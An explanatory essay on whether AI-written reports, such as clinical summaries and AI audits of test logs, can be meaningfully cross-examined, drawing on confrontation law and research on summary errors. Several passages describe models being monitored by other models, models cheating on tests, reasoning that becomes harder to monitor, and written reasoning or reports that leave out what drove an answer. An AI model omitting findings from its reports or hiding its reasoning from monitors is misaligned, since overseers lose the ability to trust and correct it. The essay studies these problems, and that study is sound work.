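# Can AI-generated reports be meaningfully cross-examined by those relying on them?

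## How AI-written reports are made and who relies on them

An AI-written report is a document that states facts or conclusions and was written wholly or mostly by an AI model. The term covers summaries, such as a digest of a patient's chart, as well as long accounts of what another AI system did during a test. Courts have long held that anyone relying on a report should be able to question its author or go to the source. The best-known way to do this is cross-examination, in which one side questions a witness it did not call. When the author is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text), there is no ordinary witness to question, so the report has to be tested another way. This is most urgent for overseers, the people or bodies who must make decisions or supervise based on reports they did not write.

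### From the source to the reader

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary of the stay for whoever treats the patient next. Researchers at Stanford built an AI tool that drafts these summaries. According to Stanford University (2026), the draft gave one line on what brought the patient in, an overview of the admission and a structured summary for each diagnosis. Doctors received drafts daily and could review, edit or ignore them (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*).

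The summary is based on the chart, which nurses, doctors and laboratories wrote during the stay, each entry for its own purpose. In one sense they wrote every fact in the summary, but none of them chose which facts to include.

Next, software picks the notes that go to the model, along with a prompt, written by somebody at the hospital or the vendor, that tells the model what to produce. These choices determine much of the content before the model generates any text. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a trial in which 284 outpatient physicians took part, testing a summariser from Epic, a large vendor of health-record software. The tool selects recent notes automatically unless the doctor picks them by hand, and it accepts at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters. For a patient with a long history, whoever set that limit may have had more influence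 on what the summary leaves out than the doctor who signs it.

Then the model generates the draft. If the author is whoever wrote the sentences, the author is the model, or perhaps the company that trained it, though nobody at that company has seen this patient's chart.

A physician who signs an AI-generated draft becomes its formal author, but how far others can rely on that signature depends on how closely the physician read the draft. In a pilot on 100 admissions at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, even though the senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, identifies the concern as automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook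 its mistakes. The evidence is limited because it comes from one pilot in one hospital system.

The family doctor sees one name on the summary, but several people contributed to it, and each can answer for a part. The nurse can say whether the patient had a fever, the engineer can say what the prompt asked for, and the physician who signed the summary can say why it was sent. None of them chose which findings the draft would mention, so none can say from memory why it includes one and leaves out another.

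Authorship is even less clear with AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or sending messages. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed private information. The manager wants to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible. The paper argues that nobody can answer those questions with confidence for most deployed agent systems.

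### What a reader needs to know about language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The usual rule is

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a number that the operator sets. Suppose a model is reviewing a log, the next word will be either "clean" or "suspicious", and "clean" scores one point higher. At T = 0.7 the draw gives "clean" about 81 per cent of the time, and at T = 0.3 about 97 per cent. A second run can therefore reach a different verdict on the same log, and the rest of the text will follow from whichever word came out. Lowering the temperature makes answers steadier, but a steady answer can be steadily wrong. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in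 *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared model summaries with human ones and reached the same conclusion at both of these temperatures, which suggests that the weaknesses they measured were not a matter of unlucky draws.

Training gives the model general knowledge, but all it has about this patient or this log is what is in its context, which consists of the prompt, the documents the software has loaded, and the text generated so far. If a note did not fit in the context, the summary will lack its content and may not show that anything is missing. This happens in practice. Kahl and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' feedback on 147 AI-generated chart summaries, and 27 of the comments concerned limits on how much text the tool could take in.

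If someone opens a new conversation the next day and asks why the report left out a finding, the model has no memory of writing it. The user can paste the report in, but the model then has only the text to go on, like any other reader. Some products advertise a memory, but it consists only of notes stored from earlier sessions and loaded into the new context.

Many models also produce written reasoning, or chain of thought, before their final answer. It is the nearest thing to an author's working notes, but the operator may store it, show users a shortened version or throw it away, so an overseer cannot count on finding it. It may also cover less of the work than it once did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes,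 while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that stronger base models and some changes of architecture improve reasoning without written steps. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

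### How summaries go wrong

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts the errors in summaries of financial texts into ten categories, including swapped entities, wrong numbers, flipped negations and dropped qualifiers. Four broader kinds are enough for most purposes. Invention, which the technical literature mostly calls hallucination, adds something the source does not support. Omission leaves out something important. Overgeneralisation states a finding more broadly or more firmly than the source does, for instance by dropping a "may". Wrong attribution credits a statement or an act to the wrong person or document.

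*Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) defines invention and omission using the sets of factual items in the source (E_src), a human-written reference summary (E_ref) and the generated summary (E_gen). Invented items are in the generated summary but in neither of the other two texts, E_gen \ (E_src ∪ E_ref). Omitted items are those in the reference that the generated summary lacks, E_ref \ E_gen.

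Anyone with the source can check a summary for inventions claim by claim. Finding an omission requires knowing what the summary should have included. Studies use a human-written reference for this, but none exists in daily use, because that is the document the hospital wanted the model to write. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) make this point about medical charts in *OmitEHR* and add that omissions are the more frequent failure.

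The physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues flagged 46 omissions across the 147 summaries and only 5 inventions. These counts come from free-text remarks by ten doctors, so they include only what the doctors happened to notice, and a reader can notice a missing fact only if they know it from another source. Lin and colleagues found far more omissions with a more thorough check. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital admissions, used a trained detector to pick the ten likeliest omissions in each summary, and asked two board-certified clinicians to review them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. That number would be lower if both clinicians had to agree, and might be higher if they reviewed more than ten candidates.

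The stronger models now rarely invent information, at least when the source is in their context. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared long answers by models and by experts about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made two such errors and GPT-5 Nano made seven. Each of the four left out between 64 and 68 points that the experts had included. Each also added at least 51 points that the papers supported and the experts had not mentioned, so some of the omissions may reflect a different judgement of what matters. But the models tended to omit the same information, which suggests systematic error, meaning error that a model repeats because of its input or training rather than by chance.

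Wrong attribution is common where a model draws on many sources. In a study of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent of answers and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. Overall, 45 per cent had at least one significant issue. ASIS International notes that, on questions specific to the BBC, the share with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent between two studies in 2025. These figures are more than a year old, and current assistants may well do better. Summaries of conversations can also attribute one speaker's words to another. AI judges are not very good at detecting this error, with a balanced accuracy of between 56 and 73 per cent in tests in *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), where guessing would score 50.

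Overgeneralisation is harder to count because whether a sentence goes too far depends on the strength of its evidence. *LLM or Human?* (2026) lists it among the recurring problems in AI-written research summaries and cites work on medical evidence in which models sometimes overstated results.

AI summaries can read well while being less informative and less faithful to their sources than human ones. Liu and colleagues asked people to compare human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without telling them which was which. The raters ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons. On a five-point scale, they rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but rated the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. Of these three qualities, readers can judge only coherence without opening the source.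 Developers have released stronger models since, so the gap between human and AI summaries may have narrowed.

### Who relies on them

Clinicians are probably the heaviest documented users of AI-written reports. An Epic spokesperson said its AI patient summaries were used more than 16 million times a month, according to a story carried by the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

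Judges have also started using AI, though more cautiously. Researchers at Northwestern University sent a survey to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of these had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the main use. Document review was less common, at 15.5 per cent, and LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 7.3 per cent used AI to summarise text or audio. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be lower. One judge, writing in Judicature, goes further and describes an interest in testing such tools for summarising evidence and drafting factual findings,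 tasks close to the core of a judge's job.

AI developers rely on AI-written reports about AI. In March 2026 OpenAI described a system, built on its model GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews the sessions of the company's internal coding agents after they end and sends suspicious cases to people, as IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported. By October the process had more stages before the human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The person who responds may therefore be reading one model's account of another model's account of what a third model did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to have one frontier agent monitor another by reviewing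 its actions and reasoning text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a safety assessment that includes a section with Claude's review of that assessment.

Some of these users openly account for what the reviewing system may miss. AISI used a monitor to search its test runs for cheating by the models being tested. Staff revised the monitor several times and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. They still present its counts as lower bounds.

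### An invented example: the 400 logs

The following invented case will serve as the running example. A company has put an AI system through 400 tests and kept a log of each. Nobody has time to read all the logs, so an AI agent reads them and writes a report for the overseer, who must decide whether to release the system. The report lists two serious failures, with their log numbers, and describes the other 398 logs as clean. But four of those 398 logs also contain serious failures, which the agent missed.

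The agent's report classifies 396 of 400 logs correctly, or 99 per cent, but it misses four of the six failures, which are what the overseer most needs to know about. The two failures it lists are real, so an overseer who looks up those logs will find them correctly reported. The errors are in its claim that the other 398 logs contain no failures, and fully checking that claim would require reading all 398, which is the work the agent was meant to save.

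The omission could have several causes, and the overseer would receive the same report in each case. The software may have cut off the longest logs before the point of failure, so the agent never had the text. The agent may have had the text but classed the failures as harmless, because of the prompt's wording or by chance. Or it may have included the four failures in its written reasoning but left them out of the final report, by mistake or otherwise.

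## What confronting the author of a report is meant to achieve

If a person had read the 400 logs, the overseer could ask them whether they had read each one to the end and what they had counted as a serious failure. Lawyers have long experience with such questions, mostly from criminal trials. Confrontation is the right of an accused person to face and question those whose statements the prosecution uses against them. No constitution gives a hospital or a company a similar right against the author of a report. But courts have explained why they want an author present and which substitutes they will accept, and their reasons are useful well outside criminal law.

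### Four weaknesses of a statement

Anyone who relies on another person's account depends on that person's perception, memory, narration and sincerity. In *Triangulating Hearsay* (1974), the legal scholar Laurence Tribe grouped these four under two inferences the listener makes. The listener first infers from the words what the speaker believes, which can go wrong if the words are ambiguous or the speaker is lying. The listener then infers from that belief what happened, which can go wrong if the speaker misperceived the event or has forgotten it.

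One American case illustrates all four. In August 1999 Michael Crawford stabbed a man who had allegedly tried to rape his wife, Sylvia. Police questioned the couple that night, and the case came to depend on whether the man had reached for a weapon before Crawford stabbed him.

- **Perception:** Sylvia told the police that she had shut her eyes and had not really watched part of the fight.
- **Memory:** Michael thought he had seen the man pull something out, but added that he remembers things wrong when "things like this happen".
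- **Narration:** Sylvia said that the man put his hand in his pocket, that Michael stabbed him and that his hands were then open. Asked whether she saw anything in his hands "at that point", she indicated that she did not. Her answer leaves open what he was holding a moment earlier.
- **Sincerity:** Sylvia was a possible suspect herself, and the police had told her that her release depended on how the investigation went.

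The traditional trial has three tools against these weaknesses. Friedman's *Confrontation Clause Re-Rooted and Transformed* describes how, for several centuries, prosecution witnesses have testified under oath, face to face with the accused and subject to cross-examination. The oath encourages sincerity by adding a penalty for lying, but it does little about honest mistakes. Presence makes the witness repeat the accusation in front of the person it may harm, and lets the judge or jury watch. Only cross-examination addresses all four weaknesses, because the questioner can ask where the witness stood, when they wrote their notes, what they meant by a word and what they stood to gain.

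The possible causes of the missed failures in the 400 logs fall under much the same headings. Truncated logs are a problem of perception. A prompt that makes the agent treat failures as harmless causes a problem of narration, because the overseer then misunderstands what the report means by "clean". Failures that appear only in the written reasoning could be a problem of narration or of something closer to sincerity. Memory fits worst, since the model retains no memory of the work.

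### Reports without their authors in American courts

Sylvia Crawford did not testify at her husband Michael's trial because of a state rule on marital privilege. Prosecutors played her recorded statement to the jury instead, and the jury convicted him of assault. At the time, a judge could admit an absent witness's statement if it seemed reliable enough. The trial judge thought hers was, partly because she was an eyewitness. An appeals court listed reasons why it was unreliable, but the state's highest court found it reliable based only on how closely it matched Michael's account.

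Justice Scalia's opinion in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) reversed that decision. It holds that the prosecution may not use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement (roughly, one made with a view to use as evidence) unless the witness is unavailable and the accused had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. On this reading, the Constitution requires reliability to be tested by cross-examination, and a judge's belief that the statement is reliable cannot replace it. The opinion overruled a test that courts had applied for 24 years, according to Justia's *Confrontation*.

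The argument was practical as well as historical. In 1999 several justices had thought it highly unlikely that an accomplice's confession could pass the reliability test. Scalia cites a later study in which appellate courts had found such statements trustworthy enough to admit, though untested, in 25 of 70 cases.

A laboratory report is less obviously an accusation than a police interview and closer to the documents that overseers read, but the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to one in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Boston police had found bags of white powder, and prosecutors used three certificates, sworn by laboratory analysts before a notary, to prove that it was cocaine. No analyst came to court. Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific testing differs from a witness's recollection and that an analyst would hardly change a result on seeing the defendant. The Court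 answered that forensic work is also open to manipulation and error, and that confrontation can expose an incompetent analyst as well as a dishonest one. The defence might have asked which tests the analysts ran, how often those tests go wrong and whether the analysts had the skill to interpret them. The certificates contained little beyond the result and the weight, so a reader could not have answered these questions from them. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), describes juries' deference to test results as a further danger.

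Prosecutors then tried sending someone else from the laboratory. A surrogate witness is a person who testifies about a report that someone or something else produced. The U.S. Supreme Court considered one in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011). Donald Bullcoming had driven into the back of a truck, and an analyst named Caylor certified his blood-alcohol level at 0.21 grams per hundred millilitres, well above the 0.16 threshold for an aggravated offence. On the day of the trial, prosecutors announced that Caylor was on unpaid leave, without saying why, and called his colleague Razatos. Razatos knew the machine and the laboratory's procedures but had neither run nor watched the test.

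New Mexico's highest court had accepted Razatos as a witness because, it reasoned, Caylor was a "mere scrivener" who copied a number from a machine. The US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Caylor had also certified that the seal on the sample was unbroken, that the sample number matched the report and that he had followed a set protocol, and a printout shows none of that. The number itself could also be wrong. The opinion cites a legal manual according to which 93 per cent of errors in such tests occur before or after the machine's analysis. It also describes a Colorado laboratory that produced at least 206 flawed readings in three years because an analyst had used the wrong amounts of a chemical additive. Razatos could not say what Caylor had done with this sample, and he did not know why Caylor was on leave.

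The majority conceded that Caylor would probably not have remembered the test, since analysts run so many. It still wanted him in court, because counsel could have asked about his skill, care and honesty. This matters for AI-written reports because, on the Court's reasoning, questioning an author who doesn't remember the work is not pointless, provided that the author has training, a record and a reputation that counsel can ask about.

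Justice Kennedy, for the four dissenters, called the demand for Caylor "a hollow formality". As many as seven analysts might work on one sample, the laboratory ran samples in batches of 40 to 60, and the machine could run unattended after hours. Bullcoming's lawyer had been able to bring out everything that Razatos did not know, and the jury had still convicted. The dissent has a point about divided work, because the analyst who signed may know little about what the other six did, much as a physician who signs an AI-drafted discharge summary may know little about how it was drafted.

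The opinions describe two possible alternatives to questioning the absent author. Razatos could have retested the stored sample and testified to his own result, though repeating the work is possible only if someone has kept the material. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with most of the majority opinion, added that the case would be different if a supervisor who had watched the test had testified, and that the Court had not ruled on raw machine output.

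The Court allowed a surrogate's testimony the following year, though the justices did not agree on why. A private laboratory, Cellmark, had produced a DNA profile from swabs taken from a rape victim. A state analyst, Sandra Lambatos, matched the profile to Sandy Williams and testified that his DNA was in the swabs. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), she relied on shipping manifests to say that the samples had gone to Cellmark and that the profile had come back. She had no first-hand knowledge of how Cellmark had made it. Four justices held that she had repeated Cellmark's findings only to explain her own opinion, not as evidence that they were true. The other five rejected that theory. But according to SCOTUSblog's *The holdings and implications of Williams v. Illinois*, one of the five, Justice Thomas, thought the report too informal to count as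 testimonial, and his vote upheld the conviction.

Justice Kagan's dissent in *Williams v. Illinois* (2012) opens with an example of what questioning an author can do. In an earlier California rape case, a Cellmark analyst reported that DNA on a bloody sweatshirt belonged to the defendant, John Kocak, and repeated this on the stand. After cross-examination, she realised that she had swapped the labels on the two control samples and that the DNA was the victim's. Kagan thinks the error would probably have stayed hidden if the prosecutor had only filed the report or had a third party present it. In her view, Lambatos, the prosecution's expert in *Williams*, could properly testify that two DNA profiles matched and that the match pointed to Williams if Cellmark had soundly tested the victim's swab, but could not vouch for that testing.

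That line became law in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). Elizabeth Rast had tested suspected drugs but left the laboratory before the trial. Her replacement, Greggory Longoni, read her notes and report, reached the same conclusions, and offered what prosecutors called an independent opinion. Asked whether Rast had run a blank test to rule out contamination, he answered, "According to the notes, yes." The Court held that when an expert relays an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and they support it only if true, the prosecution is using them as evidence that what they say is true. Longoni's opinion depended on Rast's statements in this way, because it would have been worthless if she had made up her notes.

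Longoni could still have told the jury how the laboratory usually worked, or answered hypothetical questions whose assumptions the prosecution would then have to prove separately. But he could not testify in Rast's place about what she did with these samples. The Court also repeated that the side using a report must produce its author, so it was not enough that the defendant could have summoned Rast himself.

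None of these rulings requires every author to appear. The Court left Arizona's courts to decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial, and suggested that records made for accreditation or internal quality control would not be. Medical reports written for treatment also fall outside the rule, so a hospital's discharge summary would normally be exempt however much the next doctor relies on it, because the rule depends on why someone wrote a document and not on how much harm an error in it could do.

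The doctrine may also change. In *Smith*, Justice Alito accepted the outcome but called the reasoning a "crippling wound on modern evidence law", because it pushes experts back towards the hypothetical questions that reformers had abandoned as artificial and confusing. Howe's *Alito and Gorsuch call for court to reconsider confrontation clause precedent* reports that Alito and Justice Gorsuch have since suggested that the Court may need to reconsider its confrontation cases more broadly. Alito's statement in *Franklin v. New York* calls the case law "unstable and badly in need of repair". For now, prosecutors can still lose a conviction by relying on substitute experts. Law360's *Manslaughter Verdict Vacated Over DNA Analysts' Testimony* reports that a Massachusetts appeals court vacated a 2023 manslaughter verdict because substitute DNA analysts had based their testimony on a colleague's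 work.

### Immediacy in German procedure

German criminal courts reach a similar result for a different reason. Judges lead the questioning, and the concern is less with one side's rights than with the quality of the evidence the court receives. Under the principle of immediacy, a court should take evidence directly and from the source closest to the facts.

The principle of immediacy has two forms. Formal immediacy requires the judges who decide the case to attend the whole main hearing and base their verdict on what happened there, so they cannot let someone else conduct the hearing and then decide from a file. Material immediacy requires the court to use the original source of evidence instead of a substitute. An overseer who personally studies a whole AI-written report meets something like the formal requirement but not the material one, because the logs are the source closest to the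 facts.

The central rule, in Section 250 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, is that if the proof of a fact rests on what a person perceived, the court must examine that person at the main hearing. It may not read out the record of an earlier interview or a written statement instead. German courts do still hear witnesses who report what somebody else told them, since those witnesses did perceive the conversation, but they are expected to treat such testimony with caution and look for other evidence to support it.

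Section 251 lets the court read out earlier statements in some circumstances, for instance when the witness has died or when the prosecution, the defendant and defence counsel all agree. Section 256 is more interesting here, because it covers official and routine reports whose authors may be perfectly available. It allows the court to read out, among other things:

- certificates and expert opinions from public authorities
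- doctors' certificates about bodily injuries
- findings on blood-alcohol content
- investigators' written records of their own steps, other than interviews

A German court could thus have read out a blood-alcohol finding like Caylor's without calling him. The usual justification for the statute is the same as Justice Kennedy's argument, that such reports follow a fixed routine and their authors would remember little beyond what they wrote.

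Even where an exception allows a report to be read, German judges have a separate duty under section 244 to establish the truth, and must call the author if the report leaves a real doubt that the author might clear up. Under section 256, when a specialist authority has produced an opinion collectively, the court may ask it to send one of its members to represent the opinion at the hearing. That member is in effect an authorised surrogate, which makes sense because the authority as a whole stands behind the opinion and the member probably helped form it.

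An AI-written report would fit these exceptions poorly, even where it looks routine. Courts trust a blood-alcohol finding because the method is standard and narrow, but an AI agent's method of summarising 400 logs is neither standard nor narrow.

### The European test

The European Convention on Human Rights gives an accused person the right to examine witnesses against them, or to have them examined. The European Court of Human Rights treats this right as one part of the overall fairness of a trial, so it weighs the effect of admitting an untested statement, whereas the American court excludes the statement. Its Grand Chamber set out the modern test in *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011). The Court asks whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence, whether the untested statement was the sole or decisive basis for the conviction, and whether other factors counterbalanced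 the handicap to the defence.

The two applicants in that case had different outcomes. Al-Khawaja was a doctor whom two patients accused of indecent assault. One of them died before the trial, and the court read out the statement she had given to the police. The trial judge had said that without the statement there was no case on that count. The Strasbourg court still found the trial fair. The patient who died had told two friends about the assault soon afterwards, both friends testified, and the other patient gave a strikingly similar account under cross-examination.

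Tahery's conviction for a stabbing rested on the statement of one witness, who claimed to have seen him do it but was too frightened to testify. No other witness could confirm the statement. Tahery could deny it from the stand, and the judge warned the jury to be careful, but the Court found that this was not enough. Readers who are warned that evidence is untested still have no means of testing it. The same could be said of users who are warned to check AI output for mistakes.

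*Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015) applied this test to the German rules. Two Latvian women had been robbed in their flat in Göttingen. An investigating judge questioned them before they returned to Latvia, without the suspect or a lawyer for him present. They later refused to testify, citing trauma, and the trial court read out their earlier statements. The Grand Chamber found a violation by nine votes to eight. The German court had tried hard to get the women to testify and had carefully assessed their statements, and there was other evidence, including what the women had told a neighbour and a friend. But the authorities had known that the women might soon leave and could have appointed a lawyer to question them before they did.

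The judgment also clarified that the lack of a good reason for a witness's absence weighs heavily but does not by itself make a trial unfair. If the witness's statement carried significant weight, a court must look for counterbalancing factors, even when it is unclear whether the statement was decisive. The more important the statement, the stronger those factors must be. They can include a video of the original interview, independent evidence that supports the statement, and a chance for the defence to put written questions to the witness.

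The European approach is probably a better model for overseers than the American rule, because it starts from the possibility that the author cannot appear. The release depends on the claim that 398 of the 400 logs are clean, and no other evidence supports that claim, so under the European approach most of the checking would go there. The approach would also favour preparing for questions while the author is still available, which for a model means deciding in advance what to store.

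### Whether confrontation works

Much of the traditional faith in confrontation rests on watching the witness, but research gives that faith little support. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. These people were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and correctly identified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies. People whose jobs involve catching liars did no better than others, and lies were easier to detect by listening than by watching.

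Most of these lies were told in laboratories by strangers in short recordings, with little at stake, whereas a jury at trial has more time and context. Even so, it would be odd to put much weight on demeanour after these results. An overseer who has no demeanour to observe when questioning a model therefore loses less than the legal tradition suggests.

Questioning works better when the questioner already holds evidence. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), Maria Hartwig and colleagues had police trainees interview mock suspects, some of whom had stolen a wallet. Half of the trainees had learned to hold back what they knew until the suspect had committed to a story. These trainees judged guilt correctly 85 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for the others, who had the same case file. This was one experiment with a simple crime, but it fits the case of the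 Cellmark analyst, whose mistake came to light because her answer could be compared with labels and samples.

Cross-examination can also make testimony worse. Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne, in *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened* (2003), took five- and six-year-olds to a police station and later questioned them about the visit in the style of a defence lawyer. About 85 per cent of the children changed at least one answer and a third changed all of them, whether or not the original answers were right. Tim Valentine and Katie Maras (2011) found that cross-examination also made adult eyewitnesses less accurate, though adults are less easily led than small children. Leading questions and pressure make witnesses change their answers, and somebody who does not know the truth may think each change exposes an error.

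These experiments tested eyewitnesses, and an analyst with notes in hand should be harder to pressure. There is little evidence about report authors beyond striking cases such as Kocak's, which give no rate. Analysts rarely testify. The *Bullcoming* opinion cites Michigan figures showing that they did so for 0.7 per cent of tests in 2006 and about 1 per cent in 2010. Confrontation may still improve the other 99 per cent if analysts work more carefully when they know that somebody might question them, but the court figures cannot show that.

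### Accountability and dignity

Defenders of confrontation respond to these numbers by arguing that accuracy was never its only purpose. The *Bullcoming* majority held that a court may not drop the right merely because the trial seems fair without it. Sherman Clark's *An Accuser-Obligation Approach to the Confrontation Clause* (2003) focuses on the accuser, arguing that someone who helps to convict another person ought to do so openly and stand behind the charge. Toni Massaro's *The Dignity Value of Face-to-Face Confrontations* (1988) argues that a trial should treat the accused as a participant, not merely as the subject of a file. German constitutional law has a related idea, that a defendant must not become a mere object of the proceedings.

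This argument would hold even if cross-examination never caught an error, so the studies of lie detection don't weaken it. But witnesses have dignity too, and a frightened witness or a child may suffer greatly when the accused exercises the right to question them. The strength of the argument also varies greatly between reports. An employee accused of misconduct in an AI-written report has a strong claim to face someone who will take responsibility for it. Nobody is accused in the audit of the 400 logs, so dignity adds little there, but accountability adds a great deal because people will want to know who vouched for the 398 if the system fails after release.

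A substitute for questioning the author may therefore serve one of these purposes but not another. Retesting a blood sample can expose an error without revealing whether the analyst was careless. Longoni could describe the laboratory's method but could not vouch for Rast's honesty.

| Function | How questioning a human author serves it | What a substitute has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing error | The author has to compare the report with notes, samples or other evidence | A way to find false claims and omissions that does not depend on the report itself |
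| Exposing insincerity | The author risks a penalty for lying, and questions can bring out motives and contradictions | A way to tell whether the report departs from what its author had found |
| Revealing method | The author explains what they examined, what they left out and how they reached the result | An accurate account of how this particular report came about |
| Fixing responsibility | A named person stands behind the report and can suffer consequences | Somebody who answers for the report and had the power to correct it |
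| Respecting the person affected | The person can challenge the author directly and get an answer | A real chance to object, before somebody who must respond and can change the outcome |

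## Asking the model to explain its own report

The easiest check for the overseer with the 400 logs is to ask the agent a question. Suppose log 212 is one of the four missed failures, and the overseer happens to open it and asks the agent why it reported the log as clean. The agent answers that the error was temporary, that the system recovered within a few steps, and that this fell short of a serious failure. A careful reviewer might say the same, but the answer could still be wrong about how the agent reached its verdict. For example, the software might have cut off the log before the error, so that the agent never had that part of the text when it wrote the report.

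### How the answer comes about

The software adds the question to the end of the context, and the model generates an answer token by token, just as it generated the report. The system doesn't look up the reason for calling log 212 clean, because it never stored one.

The wording of the question shapes the answer. "Why did you call log 212 clean?" assumes that there was a reason, and in the human writing that the model learned from, such questions usually get one. If the choice between "clean" and "suspicious" was close, as in the earlier example, a complete explanation would have to mention the random draw. Human reviewers don't explain their verdicts that way, so the model probably won't either. If the draw had produced "suspicious", the model would probably have answered the same kind of question with reasons for suspicion, taken from the same log.

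People can also be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none of them named position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. A human analyst who explains a report may therefore be guessing too, though the analyst can remember steps such as opening a file.

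An explanation written afterwards can still be correct. If the agent's prompt included an instruction to ignore errors from which the system recovered, that instruction may still be in the context, and the model can quote it. The overseer can then check the quote against the prompt, though a match doesn't prove that the instruction determined the verdict on log 212.

### Who is answering

A reader who types "why did you write this?" may be questioning the session that wrote the report, a new session of the same model that has only the report, or a different model. These can have access to very different information, but the chat window may look the same in each case.

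The original session can have the most information about how the report was written, because its context may still contain the prompt, the logs and the written reasoning. As a model processes text, it also computes internal values for each token, called activations, and its later output draws on them. The computation behind the word "clean" can therefore influence an answer about that word. Another copy of the same model has the same advantage if someone loads the identical text into it, because the software computes the same values again, apart from rounding.

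However, long sessions rarely keep the full text. When the context fills up, the software typically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Four hundred logs could fill a context several times over. When the overseer asks about log 212, the original session may hold only a line of notes listing it as clean, and the model's answer will then be a guess based on that line.

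A fresh copy of the model that receives only the report has neither the prompt nor the logs. It has the same training as the copy that wrote the report, so it may be able to describe how such a model tends to treat temporary errors. But it can also produce the whole reply about log 212 without access to the log, and a reader could not tell this from the wording.

A different model is in the same position as the fresh copy, except that it lacks the shared training. How much that matters depends on whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider could not learn from its output. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions and trained other models to predict the same answers. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for GPT-4o trained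 on Llama's behaviour. These are old models, and the advantage appeared only on simple tasks. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models. A model's answers about grammar matched its own internal probabilities no better than those of a similar model.

If the different model also receives the logs, it can be very useful, but it is then reviewing them afresh. It can identify a failure in log 212 but can't determine why the report left it out.

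### Whether written reasoning mentions what drove the answer

If the operator kept the agent's written reasoning, the overseer can read that instead of asking. The model wrote it before the report, so unlike a later explanation, it could have influenced the result. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it mentions the factors that drove the answer. They usually test this by planting a factor, confirming that it changes the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

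In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 explained their answers accurately. They gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and across the study such biases cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

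Those models had no special training in reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Developers have since replaced both models several times, and these rates may not hold for current ones.

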